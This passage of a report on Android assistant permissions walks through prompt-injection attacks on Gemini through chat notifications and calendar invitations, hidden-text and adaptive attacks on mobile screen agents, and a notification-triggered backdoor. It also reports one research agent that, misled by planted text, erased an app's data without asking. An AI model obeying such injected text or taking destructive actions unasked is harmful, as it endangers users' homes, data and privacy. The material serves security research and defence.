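Until then, a third-party assistant can get some access by becoming the phone's default assistant. When the user opens it, Android can share which app she is using and some of what she is doing there. Google Play also lets a default assistant ask for permission to read text messages, but according to Google's *Preview*, a page about upcoming policy changes, it must stop using that permission if the user switches to another assistant.

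The default assistant also gets a permission to carry out actions inside other apps. According to Joanne's *Define a new permission to guard role-based application executing action*, an Android code change, apps can use this permission to verify that a request comes from the assistant. But like App Functions, it works only in apps whose developers have built something for assistants to use.

A third-party agent needs accessibility access to order a coffee in an app whose developer hasn't built support for agents. The assistants that Google trusts least with its own channel therefore have to ask for the broadest access. Once the user turns it on in Settings, the agent can read and tap almost anything in every app, and Android doesn't confine it to six apps or to a separate display.

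### Google Play's rule of January 2026

Since 28 January 2026, Google Play's policy has explicitly banned apps from using accessibility access to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google says this clarifies rules it already had. In its preview of the change, Google justified the ban by saying that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent. Banking trojans do all three, and a legitimate agent could do them by mistake or because someone had manipulated it.

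The rule still permits automation that follows a fixed script. Google describes this as behaviour a person defines in advance, in the form "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y", and requires it to serve a narrow purpose that users clearly understand. A user could set her phone to open a map and press Start whenever it connects to her car. But an app on Google Play may not use accessibility access to let an AI model choose which buttons to press after she says "take me home".

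Google's ban seems to cover even an agent that acts only when the user asks, though this is arguable. Its developer might say that such an agent doesn't initiate anything by itself, but if a user's request were enough to let an AI model plan the steps, Google would not need a separate exception for fixed scripts. A script that an AI model writes once and the phone then follows unchanged is a harder case. The script is fixed, but Google's wording requires a human to have defined it.

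Accessibility tools that Google has verified are exempt if they act autonomously to help people with disabilities. A developer could therefore use AI to help a blind customer get through a badly designed checkout page. General voice assistants still do not qualify.

The rule covers apps distributed through Google Play, but not an agent downloaded from its maker's website. The policy does not make Android check whether a script or a model chose a tap, so Google has to enforce the rule by reviewing apps and suspending those that break it. This gives Google a good deal of power over a company that wants to sell an assistant to millions of people, but almost none over criminals, who can spread their trojans elsewhere.

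Restricted settings and Play Protect's block on risky installations affect sideloaded agents as well as sideloaded malware. Users of an honest agent may also see a warning that the access can put their "security & privacy at risk", which Android Authority found in the stricter version of restricted settings. Advanced Protection removes accessibility access even from agents from Google Play, because they lack the accessibility-tool label.

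None of these measures restricts Gemini's screen automation, because it comes with the phone and doesn't use accessibility access. Google can reasonably say that Computer Control is safer because it limits sessions and uses a separate display. But users can't choose that design for a rival's agent.

### What each kind of access allows

Notification access, accessibility access and the two system channels differ a great deal in how closely they resemble what a trojan has:

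| Access | What it can read | What it can do | Who has to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's notification access | Notifications from other apps, possibly without one-time codes | Answer or dismiss notifications and press their buttons | The user, in Settings |
| Third-party agent's accessibility access | Almost everything on the screen, including most codes | Tap, swipe and type in almost any app | The user, in Settings; Google Play bars apps from using it for AI planning |
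| App Functions | What an app's developer chooses to share | Tasks the developer chooses to offer | The developer and the user |
| Computer Control | The screens of up to six apps in a session | Tap, swipe and type in those apps | The phone's maker, by preinstalling the assistant, and then the user |
| Typical banking trojan, with notification and accessibility access | Notifications, and almost everything on the screen, including most codes | All that both permissions allow, often including giving itself more permissions and preventing its removal | A user whom it has deceived |

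A third-party agent with accessibility access could do nearly everything in the trojan's row. Users can remove it only because its developer hasn't written it to stop them. With Computer Control, Android sets some of the limits itself, so they should hold even if Gemini makes a mistake.

The table also shows why no single comparison between assistants and malware is enough. An assistant that only calls App Functions has much less power than a trojan. But Gemini can combine several kinds of access on one phone, reading a message through notification access and then operating an app through Computer Control. A feature that looks modest alone may matter more when the assistant can act on what it has read.

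### Do assistants receive one-time codes?

Google's documentation leaves unclear whether Gemini receives the one-time codes that Android 15 hides from most apps with notification access. It is clearer about other companies' agents, which normally get only a placeholder instead of the code, as KDE's program did, unless the user has also linked the agent to a watch or set it as the home screen app.

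In OmniROM's copy of the published source code, an app can qualify for the full text by holding a special permission or by carrying the same signature as the phone's system software. The Bayton inventory does not list that permission for the Google app. It also records that Google signed the app with its own key, which presumably isn't the one Samsung uses for its system software. This suggests that Gemini would see only the placeholder, at least on a Samsung phone.

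This evidence is incomplete. A copy of Android's source code published by e Foundation contains another switch that can let an app receive sensitive notifications. Android could set this switch for the Google app even if the app listed no permission, so the inventory can't rule it out. The inventory also doesn't show whether the Google app's signature matches the system's on Google's own Pixel phones.

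The published lists of trusted apps do not settle the matter either. Android Authority's list does not mention assistants. The Android Open Source Project's list of roles explains what an app must be able to do to become the default assistant, but does not cover codes. The owner of a particular phone could check by having a harmless code sent to it and asking Gemini to read the notification aloud.

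Other preinstalled assistants probably receive codes if they have notification access and the manufacturer has signed them with its system key. This follows from the source code, but nobody seems to have documented a case, so naming a particular assistant would be a guess.

Assistants may also be able to read codes that Android redacts from notifications. An agent with accessibility access can read a code from the screen, as a trojan can, and an assistant with permission to read texts can find it in the message. According to Android Developers, Android 17's three-hour delay doesn't apply to the "default SMS assistant app", a term that could mean the default texting app, the default assistant, or both. If Help Net Security is right that digital assistants are exempt, Gemini could read a code in a text immediately, even if Android had hidden it in the notification.

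The answer matters most for accounts that someone can open with only a texted code, as with some of the messaging apps Lei and colleagues studied. A stranger who tricked an assistant into passing on such a code wouldn't need a password. Google evidently decided that most apps should not see these codes even with the user's permission, so it would be useful to know whether it made an exception for its own apps.

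### What Google promises for Gemini Intelligence

Gemini Intelligence is Google's name for a group of Android features that includes operating apps, filling in forms, and Magic Cue, which offers relevant information without being asked. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes safeguards for all of these. Some of these safeguards already worked in the beta version of screen automation, while others were still planned.

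#### Safeguards in the beta

Users can already decide whether Gemini may operate apps at all. The setting offers "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to, and Google says Gemini can reach only the apps the user has allowed.

The user can also see that Gemini is working, whereas trojans try to stay hidden. She can open a live view of the virtual display and stop the task or take it over. If she switches to something else, a small notice that she can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

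Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control for the riskiest steps, which Google says include entering a password or payment details, signing in, and completing a purchase. Gemini also "aims to" ask before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. A trojan could read and enter a one-time code by itself, so requiring the user to look at the order and finish it is a better safeguard, if it works.

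But these confirmations seem to depend at least partly on Gemini recognising that a step is risky. Android itself shows the dialog asking whether Gemini may operate an app, and it enforces the six-app limit. Google describes the other pauses less firmly, and warns on its help page that Gemini might buy something without permission. It also warns that malicious instructions in an app, email or website could make Gemini place an order without confirmation, change an address or send messages.

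Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and says that users are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. But watching every tap would defeat much of the purpose of the feature, which works in the background so that people can do something else.

Google also lists technologies that protect the data behind features such as Magic Cue, both on the phone and in the cloud, and says that outside experts audit key parts of its security system. These measures can help keep other people from accessing the data, but they don't prevent Gemini from misusing an app if it misunderstands something or follows a stranger's instruction.

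#### Safeguards still to come

When Google published its description, it promised a setting "later this year" for turning on automation in specific apps. Android already requests permission before Gemini uses an app for the first time, so the new setting would presumably make those choices easier to review and change.

Google also said it would "soon" add assistants to the Privacy Dashboard, the page where Android shows which apps have used sensitive permissions. The dashboard would list the assistants that had been active in the past 24 hours and the apps they had used. That could reveal that an assistant had opened a shopping app while the phone's owner was asleep. As described, the dashboard would not show what the assistant did in those apps, and activity from two days earlier would no longer appear. It is unclear whether either feature had reached phones by December 2026.

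Google was least definite about its defences against prompt injection. It wrote that it was "building new safeguards into Android" for when Gemini acts on a user's behalf, and compared them to the protections in the Chrome browser's auto browse feature. It gave no date for them and no figures on how many attacks they would stop. It had already released screen automation to the public, with a warning against using it for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information.

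## Can a message take over an assistant that reads notifications?

Yes, in 2025 an ordinary chat message from a stranger could make Gemini open an Android user's windows or put her on a video call when she asked it to read out her notifications. The security company SafeBreach demonstrated these and other effects and described them in *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026). It reported the flaw to Google on 17 August 2025, Google confirmed a fix on 14 November, and SafeBreach published its findings in June 2026. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used the flaw. The attacker did not have to get an app onto the phone or ask for a permission, so most of Android's defences against malware did not apply.

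### Calendar invitations

The notification attack grew out of an earlier study of calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Gemini's website, its mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send her an invitation containing instructions for Gemini. Gemini might then follow them when she asked about her upcoming meetings.

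Some people set their calendars to show invitations only from senders they know, or only after they respond. The researchers thought most people had probably kept the default setting. They also pointed out that allowing only known senders would not block invitations from a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes, each with the researchers' own risk rating:

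| What the attack does | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Changes what Gemini tells the user in one conversation | Abusive language (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Changes Gemini's long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misuses the tool Gemini is already using | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Makes Gemini use a different tool | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
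| Makes Gemini open other apps | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of her (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading from one victim to the next (critical) |

The last class worked only on Android, where Gemini could open other apps. Some demonstrations were narrower than their names suggest. For example, the email theft sent the attacker only the email's subject line. The researchers did not demonstrate the disinformation scenario, because someone else had already altered Gemini's memory this way. They describe the attack that spreads between victims as something a criminal could build from the email theft.

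Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats rate high to critical, though ten out of 14 is 71%. They adapted their scoring from a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact score reflects the worst of the possible harms to the victim's money, daily life, safety and privacy. They rate opening a window critical because someone could then photograph the victim at home, or a burglar could climb in.

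The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks required a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, the victim's email address and less than a day's preparation. They could be launched at any time, and the victim only had to do something she did often. That gives an average of 2.5, which counts as "very likely".

These scores measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. The researchers ran all their tests on their own accounts, and an attack they rated "very likely" may never have happened anywhere else. They also don't report how many of their attempts failed. The study is good evidence that the attacks were possible with little effort, but it doesn't estimate how many people were likely to suffer one.

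### Google's first defences

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five defences for Gemini, which it had also trained on examples of such attacks:

- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, look for malicious instructions in content such as emails and files and filter them out.
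- Reminders placed around the content tell Gemini to keep to the user's task.
- Gemini removes suspicious links from its answers and does not load images from outside addresses.
- It asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- It tells her when it has blocked an attack, with a link to an explanation.

In a statement printed in the study, Google said it had rerun the researchers' attacks, along with many variations, and confirmed that the defences worked. It called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its products.

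Google did not publish the results of those tests. The only success rate in its June post is that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure doesn't measure how well Gemini resists hidden instructions, and WhatsApp messages don't pass through Gmail.

Nassi and colleagues had forecast that a full set of good defences would make every attack "unlikely" and leave no risk above medium. An attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and perhaps several months.

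Or Yair, one of the three researchers and the head of a research team at SafeBreach, reported a way past Google's defences about two months after the June post. He had used trial and error, without inside knowledge, to work out how they behaved. Google's defences were much easier to beat than the forecast suggested. This does not quite refute the forecast, because the researchers had assumed a particular set of defences. One of these was to compare what Gemini would do with and without the outside content, and Google's post does not mention it.

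### From invitations to messages

Gemini's Utilities feature can read notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and ordinary texting apps. Yair found that a message in any of them could influence Gemini. The Hacker News points out that the flaw affected only Android, because Gemini can't read notifications this way on iPhones or the web.

In the simplest case, the attack changed what Gemini told the user. If a driver asks whether she has any messages, Gemini might say that her manager wants her to upload documents to a shared folder, although he sent no such request. She can't safely look at the screen to check. The attacker doesn't need to know her manager's name, because SafeBreach showed that Gemini could attribute the false message to someone who really had messaged her.

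A false message of this kind is more dangerous than an ordinary phishing text from an unknown number, because the user's own assistant tells her that someone she knows has written. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* also describes hands-free use, such as driving, as especially risky. People are most likely to ask to hear their notifications when they can't pick up the phone and read them.

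Other effects occurred outside the conversation. SafeBreach made Gemini open a window through Google Home, and said an attacker could also control other devices, such as boilers and lights. Gemini could also open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location or downloaded a file to her phone.

In another demonstration, Gemini opened Zoom, joined a meeting and streamed video from the phone. For this test, Yair set up the phone so that a computer he controlled stood in for a trusted website. A real attacker would have had to arrange the website as well as send a message.

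Two effects could outlast the conversation. Gemini saved a false name for the user, "Danny", in its long-term memory. The false name is harmless, but a more damaging falsehood could also affect her conversations with Gemini on a tablet or a smart speaker, because the memory belongs to her Google account. SafeBreach also got Gemini to schedule a task that would read her recent messages at 8 p.m. every day, but did not show the messages going to an attacker. The greater danger is presumably that Gemini would then read any new malicious message without the user asking.

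The 2025 study achieved neither of these lasting effects. However, SafeBreach's list of what still worked does not include the theft of emails or meeting titles. Google's stricter checks on links may explain this, since the earlier thefts sent the information out through links. The 2025 method for triggering actions also failed every time Yair tried it unchanged. Google's first defences therefore did some good, even though he found another way to trigger most of the same actions.

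Google had also made Gemini check that the user agreed to sensitive actions, but the check could pass even when she had not knowingly agreed.

SafeBreach did not report stealing a one-time code or making a payment. It also did not say how many times it tried the attack that worked, so outsiders can't tell how often it succeeded.

### Fewer steps than in 2019

The people behind the fake BtcTurk apps of 2019 also wanted to exploit notification access, but they had to get it for themselves. Someone attacking Gemini could use the access that the user had already given to Google:

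| | Fake BtcTurk app, 2019 | Message to Gemini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had to deliver | An app, which Google Play had to accept and the victim had to install | A message that produced a notification |
| Permission | The victim had to grant the app notification access | The victim had already granted it to the Google app |
| What the victim did next | Entered her password in a fake login form | Asked Gemini to read her notifications and, for some effects, answered it |
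| What the attacker gained | The text of her messaging and email notifications, including login codes, and the ability to dismiss them | Influence over what Gemini told her and did with its tools |
| How long it lasted | Until she removed the app or its permission | Usually one conversation, but longer if he changed Gemini's memory or scheduled a task |

In 2019, Google's reviewers could have rejected the app, and the customer could have declined to install it or refused it notification access. When the attack came as a message, there was no app for Google Play to review or Play Protect to scan.

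Locking the phone may not have stopped the attack either, if the user had let Gemini read notifications while the phone was locked. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* also lists controlling most smart devices among the things Gemini can do on a locked phone. SafeBreach doesn't report testing the attack this way.

The attacker gained much less, however. His message did nothing unless the user asked Gemini for her notifications, and it could not open a window if she had no smart home devices.

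SafeBreach warned that attackers could use faked messages against millions of people, because they would not need to research each victim first. Sending messages to that many people is easier than persuading them to install an app. But many recipients would never ask Gemini to read their notifications, and neither SafeBreach nor Google says how many people use the feature. Google might also notice the same instructions arriving on thousands of phones.

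*Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) and The Hacker News both report that there was no evidence of real attacks. This is reassuring, but such attacks could be harder for outsiders to find than malware. ESET could examine the fake BtcTurk apps because the attackers had to publish them. A malicious message goes to one person, often in an encrypted chat, and someone who acted on a request falsely attributed to her manager might never suspect Gemini. Google is better placed to look for such attacks, but it has not published the results of any search of its own records.

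### How good is the fix?

Google took 89 days from SafeBreach's report to confirm that improvements to its content classifier had dealt with the attacks. The first set of defences had taken about four months. Nobody knows how long the flaw had existed before Yair found it. SafeBreach kept the details private for more than six months after the fix, which gave criminals less chance to exploit it.

The fix runs on Google's servers, so it could reach every user without an update to the phone or the app. This is an advantage over many of Android's earlier defences. Redaction, for example, requires Android 15 or later, while a better classifier on Google's servers also helps people with much older phones.

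The disadvantage is that users and outside researchers can't see whether the fix is in place or when Google changes it. Jungco notes that SafeBreach listed no CVE, a public reference number that companies use to track security flaws. An employer can check which version of Android its staff have, but has no similar way to check a classifier on Google's servers.

A classifier also can only block attacks it recognises, so it may stop the messages SafeBreach used and many variations but miss one that looks different. Google announced classifiers in June 2025, before Yair reported the notification attack. The June post gave emails and files as examples of what the classifiers checked and did not mention notifications from chat apps, so the classifiers may not have covered those notifications well.

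*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google's security team responds to new attacks. The team can make some changes quickly by adjusting fixed rules, such as which tools Gemini may use one after another. Retraining the models takes longer. The team generates many variations of an attack, trains the models on some and keeps others for testing. It then simulates attacks with a defence on and off to measure the difference.

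That is a sensible way to test a defence, but Google has not published the results. Gavish reports that attacks succeed less often, without giving the success rate before or after. He reports a 75% improvement in generating test data, but this doesn't show how many attacks get through. The tests he describes cover apps such as Gmail and Docs, not notifications on a phone.

Useful figures would show how often the original messages worked before and after the fix, and how often new messages work when the attacker knows about the fix and tries to get round it. The success rate of new messages matters more, because Yair defeated the first defences by adapting to them. Without it, the main evidence that the notification attack no longer works is Google's own confirmation.

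### Is the design at fault?

SafeBreach argues that better filters will not be enough while the model is a single "magic box" that takes in instructions and outside text together, because an attacker only has to make the outside text look legitimate enough. Jungco quotes Yair as telling Dark Reading that "all external input is a potential instruction".

Google partly agrees. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". In August 2025, after the researchers presented the calendar attacks at the Black Hat security conference, Google's Andy Wen said the problem was "going to be with us for a while". Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports his comment and describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare".

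*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, a security alert from the University of Hong Kong, describes another problem with calendar invitations, a flaw that let attackers access private meeting details and create deceptive events.

Google can still limit what the model does next, even if attackers can always find a way to mislead it. A user who asks Gemini for her messages doesn't need it to open a window. Nassi and colleagues recommended asking for confirmation before Gemini acts on anything it has read from outside. They also suggested a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort because it relies on the user to notice.

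Such limits would also interrupt ordinary requests. Someone who asks Gemini to read a dinner invitation and add it to her calendar would have to confirm the request. If this happens several times a day, she may start agreeing without paying attention.

The notification attack also shows that the form of the confirmation matters. A spoken "yes" is part of the conversation, which a malicious message may already have influenced. A separate Android dialog naming the window at home that Gemini is about to open would be much harder to manipulate. It would be less convenient for a driver, who can probably wait until she has parked to open the window. SafeBreach is right that classifiers alone can't solve the problem, but a reliable confirmation could prevent much of the harm without completely redesigning the model. It wouldn't stop faked messages, because Gemini only has to speak to deliver them.

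### What users can switch off

The most direct protection is to turn off the Google app's notification access in the phone's settings. A user can also disconnect Utilities in Gemini's Connected Apps settings. This should remove more of Gemini's abilities, because the 2025 attacks also used Utilities to open web pages and other apps.

Neither change stops Gemini from reading emails or calendar invitations. Nassi and colleagues advise people to keep an assistant's connections to a minimum. Someone who never uses Gemini to control her home could therefore disconnect Google Home as well. She could also set her calendar to show invitations only from people she knows, although Google warns that this may reveal to other senders that they are not in her contacts.

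This flaw probably now poses little risk to most people, since Google has fixed it and nobody has found real attacks. Whether to leave the access on depends mainly on how useful it is to them. A blind person or a delivery driver may rely on hearing messages read aloud, but someone who always checks the screen loses little by turning it off.

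## How do agents that read and tap the screen hold up in attack tests?

Most of these agents hold up badly. In tests from 2025 and 2026, crude attacks misled agents about one time in ten, but attacks tailored to each agent worked more than eight times in ten. The defences researchers tried helped only a little. However, most agents tested were research software, and none of the tests covered Gemini's screen automation with Google's safeguards.

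### Screenshots and interface text

A screenshot agent works from pictures of the screen, as Gemini does when it operates apps. Other agents read the interface as text, from the same tree of elements that screen readers use. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues note in *Not an A11y* (2026) that reading the tree is cheaper and more reliable than using screenshots alone. Many agents use both screenshots and the tree.

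If a user asks an agent to buy a red coat, a screenshot agent can see from the photos which coat is red. A text agent has only the descriptions that the app's developer wrote for screen readers, and it can't tell the coats apart if those just read "image".

Each kind of agent can also pick up text that the user misses. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) explains that text agents can read descriptions that never appear on the screen, and can select buttons too small or transparent for a person to tap. An instruction hidden only in these descriptions doesn't affect an agent that relies on screenshots, but a screenshot can still contain text that a person may overlook because its colour is so close to the background.

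### Content that anyone can post

The weakest attacker in these studies can post text in an app, as a seller, advertiser or social media user might, but can't change the app or the phone. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents against such an attacker. The agents had 58 tasks in eight apps on a simulated phone, and the researchers' software placed misleading text on the screen in more than 500 variations.

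Blunt instructions misled the agents in 9.8% of tests. Text that mentioned the agent's task misled them in 24.8%, and text that people wrote for the specific situation misled them in 28.8%. Software can generate text that mentions the task automatically, so an attacker would gain little by writing each message by hand.

The specially written text worked best at making an agent stop too early, which it did in 43.1% of tests, compared with 34.9% for making it tap something and 8.5% for making it leave the page or app. In a smaller test with one agent and 18 tasks, Liu and colleagues put all three kinds of text on the screen together and misled the agent 83.3% of the time.

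Stopping early may only annoy the user, but one agent did real damage. The researchers had asked it to delete one recipe from a recipe app. After reading a false message that the task was impossible, it decided the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data without asking for confirmation.

Even without an attack, these agents completed only 25.9% of the tasks on average, and they completed about ten percentage points fewer with the specially written text. Several of the apps, such as an expense tracker and a calendar, mostly contain the user's own entries, so it is unclear how a stranger's text would get into them.

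In a second test, Liu and colleagues used screenshots from 14 popular commercial apps, including YouTube and Spotify, and asked models to choose a single action. They gave each model the interface text, the screenshot or both. The misleading text appeared in both the interface text and the screenshot, so no model had the advantage of not seeing it.

| Model | Misled with text only | Misled with screenshot only | Misled with both |
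|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

The models did better at ordinary tasks when given screenshots instead of text, but they were also easier to mislead. With no attack, GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time from screenshots and 62% from text. Liu and colleagues suspect that models tend to accept what they see in a picture and consider its context less carefully than they would with text. They did not test this explanation, and all three models are now old.

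### Text the user can't see

Deivasigamani and colleagues at Radboud University studied agents that mainly read interface text. They put instructions in nine places, including a notification, a web page, a calendar event and a contact's notes. In one test, an app showed harmless text on the screen and hid the instruction in a description that only software could read.

The researchers ran 420 trials on Samsung phones with two agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. Each agent used two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. In nearly all the trials, the planted text was meant to make the agent open Settings, find the phone's build number and report it.

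MobileRun did this in 82% of trials with Gemma and 54% with Qwen, averaged over the nine places. Mobile-Use did it in 75% with Gemma and 15% with Qwen. The comparison is slightly unfair to MobileRun, because one of the nine attacks altered a stored guide to using an app, and Mobile-Use has no such guides. That attack succeeded in all 20 trials. Without it, MobileRun's averages would be 80% and 49%.

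The instruction that never appeared on the screen worked in 95% of MobileRun's trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. Mobile-Use followed it in four of five trials with Gemma and two of five with Qwen. A user watching every step would have had no warning until the agent opened Settings.

The choice of model clearly mattered, and the agent's design seems to have mattered too. With Qwen, an instruction in a grocery list worked in 18 of MobileRun's 20 trials but in none of Mobile-Use's five. Mobile-Use splits planning and acting between several components, which may have helped. But five trials are too few to be sure, and some settings or search history may have carried over from one trial to the next.

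A build number is also harmless, so an agent that readily reports it might still refuse to send someone a password. But counting only finished attacks misses some failures. Mobile-Use with Qwen completed the attacker's task in 15% of trials but took at least one step towards it in 27.5%.

The attacker also needs different access depending on where he places the attack. Anyone can send a text message that produces a notification, and many people can send a calendar invitation. To write in the notes for the contact "Mom", or to change an agent's stored guide, he would need some other way into the user's data. The study doesn't test how he would get that access.

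In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more to start with, a malicious app already on the phone. They tested five open-source agents that use screenshots, on a Google and a Motorola phone, with 20 trials of each attack. The agents run on a computer and control the phone through a connection meant for developers, so they don't need accessibility access.

The malicious app could show the agents text too faint for a person to see, judging by earlier research on human vision. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read such text in at least 18 of 20 trials. The agents could also read text in the corners of the screenshot, which the phone's rounded display hides from its owner. These results don't show how often an agent would obey a hidden command, because the faint text was a harmless sentence.

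The tests of the other attacks did measure harm, and most of these attacks succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 trials where they applied. Zhang and colleagues altered screenshots before four of the agents received them, and got four agents to run a command on the connected computer. In three agents, an app with no permissions could intercept text as the agent entered it, though for two of these it worked only with certain characters, such as accented or Chinese ones. One combined attack started from an ordinary app on the phone and ran a command on the computer, which a trojan on the phone normally can't reach.

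Two of the seven attacks required the malicious app to have accessibility access. One used it to show a fake login page and the other to record what the agent typed, and both worked every time. Banking trojans already steal people's passwords this way, so the results mainly show that having an agent do the typing gives no protection against these attacks.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

Most attack tests put the same misleading text in the same place for every agent. An agent that takes another route through the app never sees the text, and the test counts it as safe. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents missed the text in 12% to 23% of cases when a person with security training chose a fixed place for it.

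The MobileProbe system first watches the agent do the task normally. It then chooses a page where the agent is about to make an important decision and writes several misleading texts to suit that page. If the agent ignores them, MobileProbe revises them and tries again, with at most 15 live attempts per case. With this method, agents missed the text in only 4% to 6% of cases.

Jin and colleagues tested three agents on 83 cases in 12 apps, with three runs of each. One agent used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model alone. Another combined it with UI-Ins, a smaller model that locates buttons, and the third used GUI-Owl, a model small enough to run on a phone. For comparison, the researchers also tried fixed wording from Liu and colleagues and from *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), by Chen, Song and colleagues, and wording that an AI model wrote without revising it. All three methods used the places that MobileProbe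 chose.

| Wording | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from earlier tests | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| Written once by an AI model | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Revised by MobileProbe | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GUI-Owl were equally easy to mislead with revised wording, but testing only the fixed wording would have made Gemini 3.1 Pro look fairly safe and GUI-Owl much less so. Similarly, Google's first defences for the Gemini assistant stopped the original calendar attacks but not a revised method.

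A real attacker usually can't watch a victim's agent or try an attack 15 times on the victim's phone. But an attacker who can get the same agent can test attacks on their own phone and post only the version that worked. The success rate should still be lower, because the victim's agent may take different steps, as the agents in the study sometimes did between runs.

The overall figures also combine two kinds of attacker. In 44 cases, the attacker only posted text in an email, a message, a social media post or a shop listing, and this worked 78% to 82% of the time. In the other 39, a tampered version of an app showed the agent a false dialog box. This worked 89% to 96% of the time, but the attacker first had to persuade the victim to install the app, as makers of trojans do. Jin and colleagues also counted an attack as successful as soon as the agent pressed Accept, whether or not anything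 harmful followed.

Users might not notice many of these attacks. When Jin and colleagues tried to steal or change data during tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro could normally complete, it still finished the user's task after 68% of the successful attacks. GUI-Owl, which is less capable, did so after 46%. A better agent may therefore give its user less reason to suspect that something went wrong.

Jin and colleagues counted an attempt to disrupt a task as successful if the agent then failed the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 45% of the tasks without an attack, so some of the attacks' counted successes may be ordinary failures. But attempts to steal or change data succeeded even more often, so ordinary failures can't explain the high success rates. The tests did not include banking or health apps, where an agent's developer might add stricter checks.

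### Are notifications a weak way to attack an agent?

Jin and colleagues left notifications out of their tests, reasoning that a banner has little room for text and may disappear before the agent takes its next screenshot. Yet messages in notifications had misled the Gemini assistant in 2025. The difference may be that a screen agent sees only the banner, while Gemini reads the notification's text.

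In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent text messages to a simulated phone while agents worked on 61 easy tasks. One agent received screenshots, one received interface text, and one received both. The resulting notifications appeared in both the screenshots and the interface text, and falsely suggested that the task was already finished.

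With GPT-4o, the notification misled the screenshot agent in 59% of tasks, the agent with both screenshots and text equally often, and the text agent in only 29%. These results count against the idea that banners are a weak channel because screenshot agents rarely catch them, since the screenshot agent should then have been the hardest to mislead.

Neither kind of agent did consistently better with the other four models. With GLM-4V-Plus, the notification misled the screenshot agent in 75% of tasks and the text agent in 11%. With the other three, it misled the text agent slightly more often. So the difference between seeing a banner and reading its text doesn't explain why notifications worked against Gemini.

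*AgentRAE* (2026) also uses notifications to attack screenshot agents. The notification triggers a hidden behaviour that someone has already built into the agent's model, so the attacker needs far more than the victim's phone number. But the attack is further evidence that banners can reach these agents.

Jin and colleagues' two objections still partly hold. In the experiment, the researchers controlled when the message arrived, whereas a stranger would have to guess when the agent was working. A collapsed notification also shows only about 40 characters, which is enough to claim falsely that a task is finished but hardly enough to explain where to find a file and whom to send it to.

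Both problems largely disappear when the user asks an agent to check notifications. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested this by having agents open the notification panel, where a message stays until someone clears it. With Gemma, MobileRun followed the planted instruction in 16 of 20 trials and Mobile-Use in 4 of 5. With Qwen, MobileRun followed it in 5 of 20 and Mobile-Use in none.

Screenshots seemed to help here. MobileRun with Gemma followed the notification in all ten trials when it had only interface text, and in six of ten when it also had screenshots. With Qwen, the number fell from five trials to none. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for misleading text inside apps, so these results don't establish that either kind of agent is safer in general.

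Timing is a better explanation for the disagreement. An attacker who wants to interrupt an agent during another task has to send a short message at the right moment, and Jin and colleagues had good reason to rate that as unreliable. An attacker targeting Gemini could send the message hours earlier and wait for the user to ask for her notifications. Gemini would then read the message as part of its task, and it could be much longer than a banner. Notifications are therefore a strong channel for attacking any assistant whose job includes reading them.

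### Defences and their cost

Chen, Song and colleagues tested two defences. In one, called reflection, the agent reviews its own work. In the other, the model reasons at greater length before it acts. Most of the 110 test cases involved false pop-ups or text messages that appeared during a task, and the rest included harmful requests from the user and sensitive data left on the phone. The attack rates below exclude cases where the agent failed on its own.

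| Defence and model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, GPT-4o | 54.9%, 48.8% | 34.6%, 38.2% |
| Reflection, GPT-5 chat | 41.7%, 34.6% | 45.5%, 47.3% |
| Longer reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0%, 40.0% | 50.0%, 40.9% |
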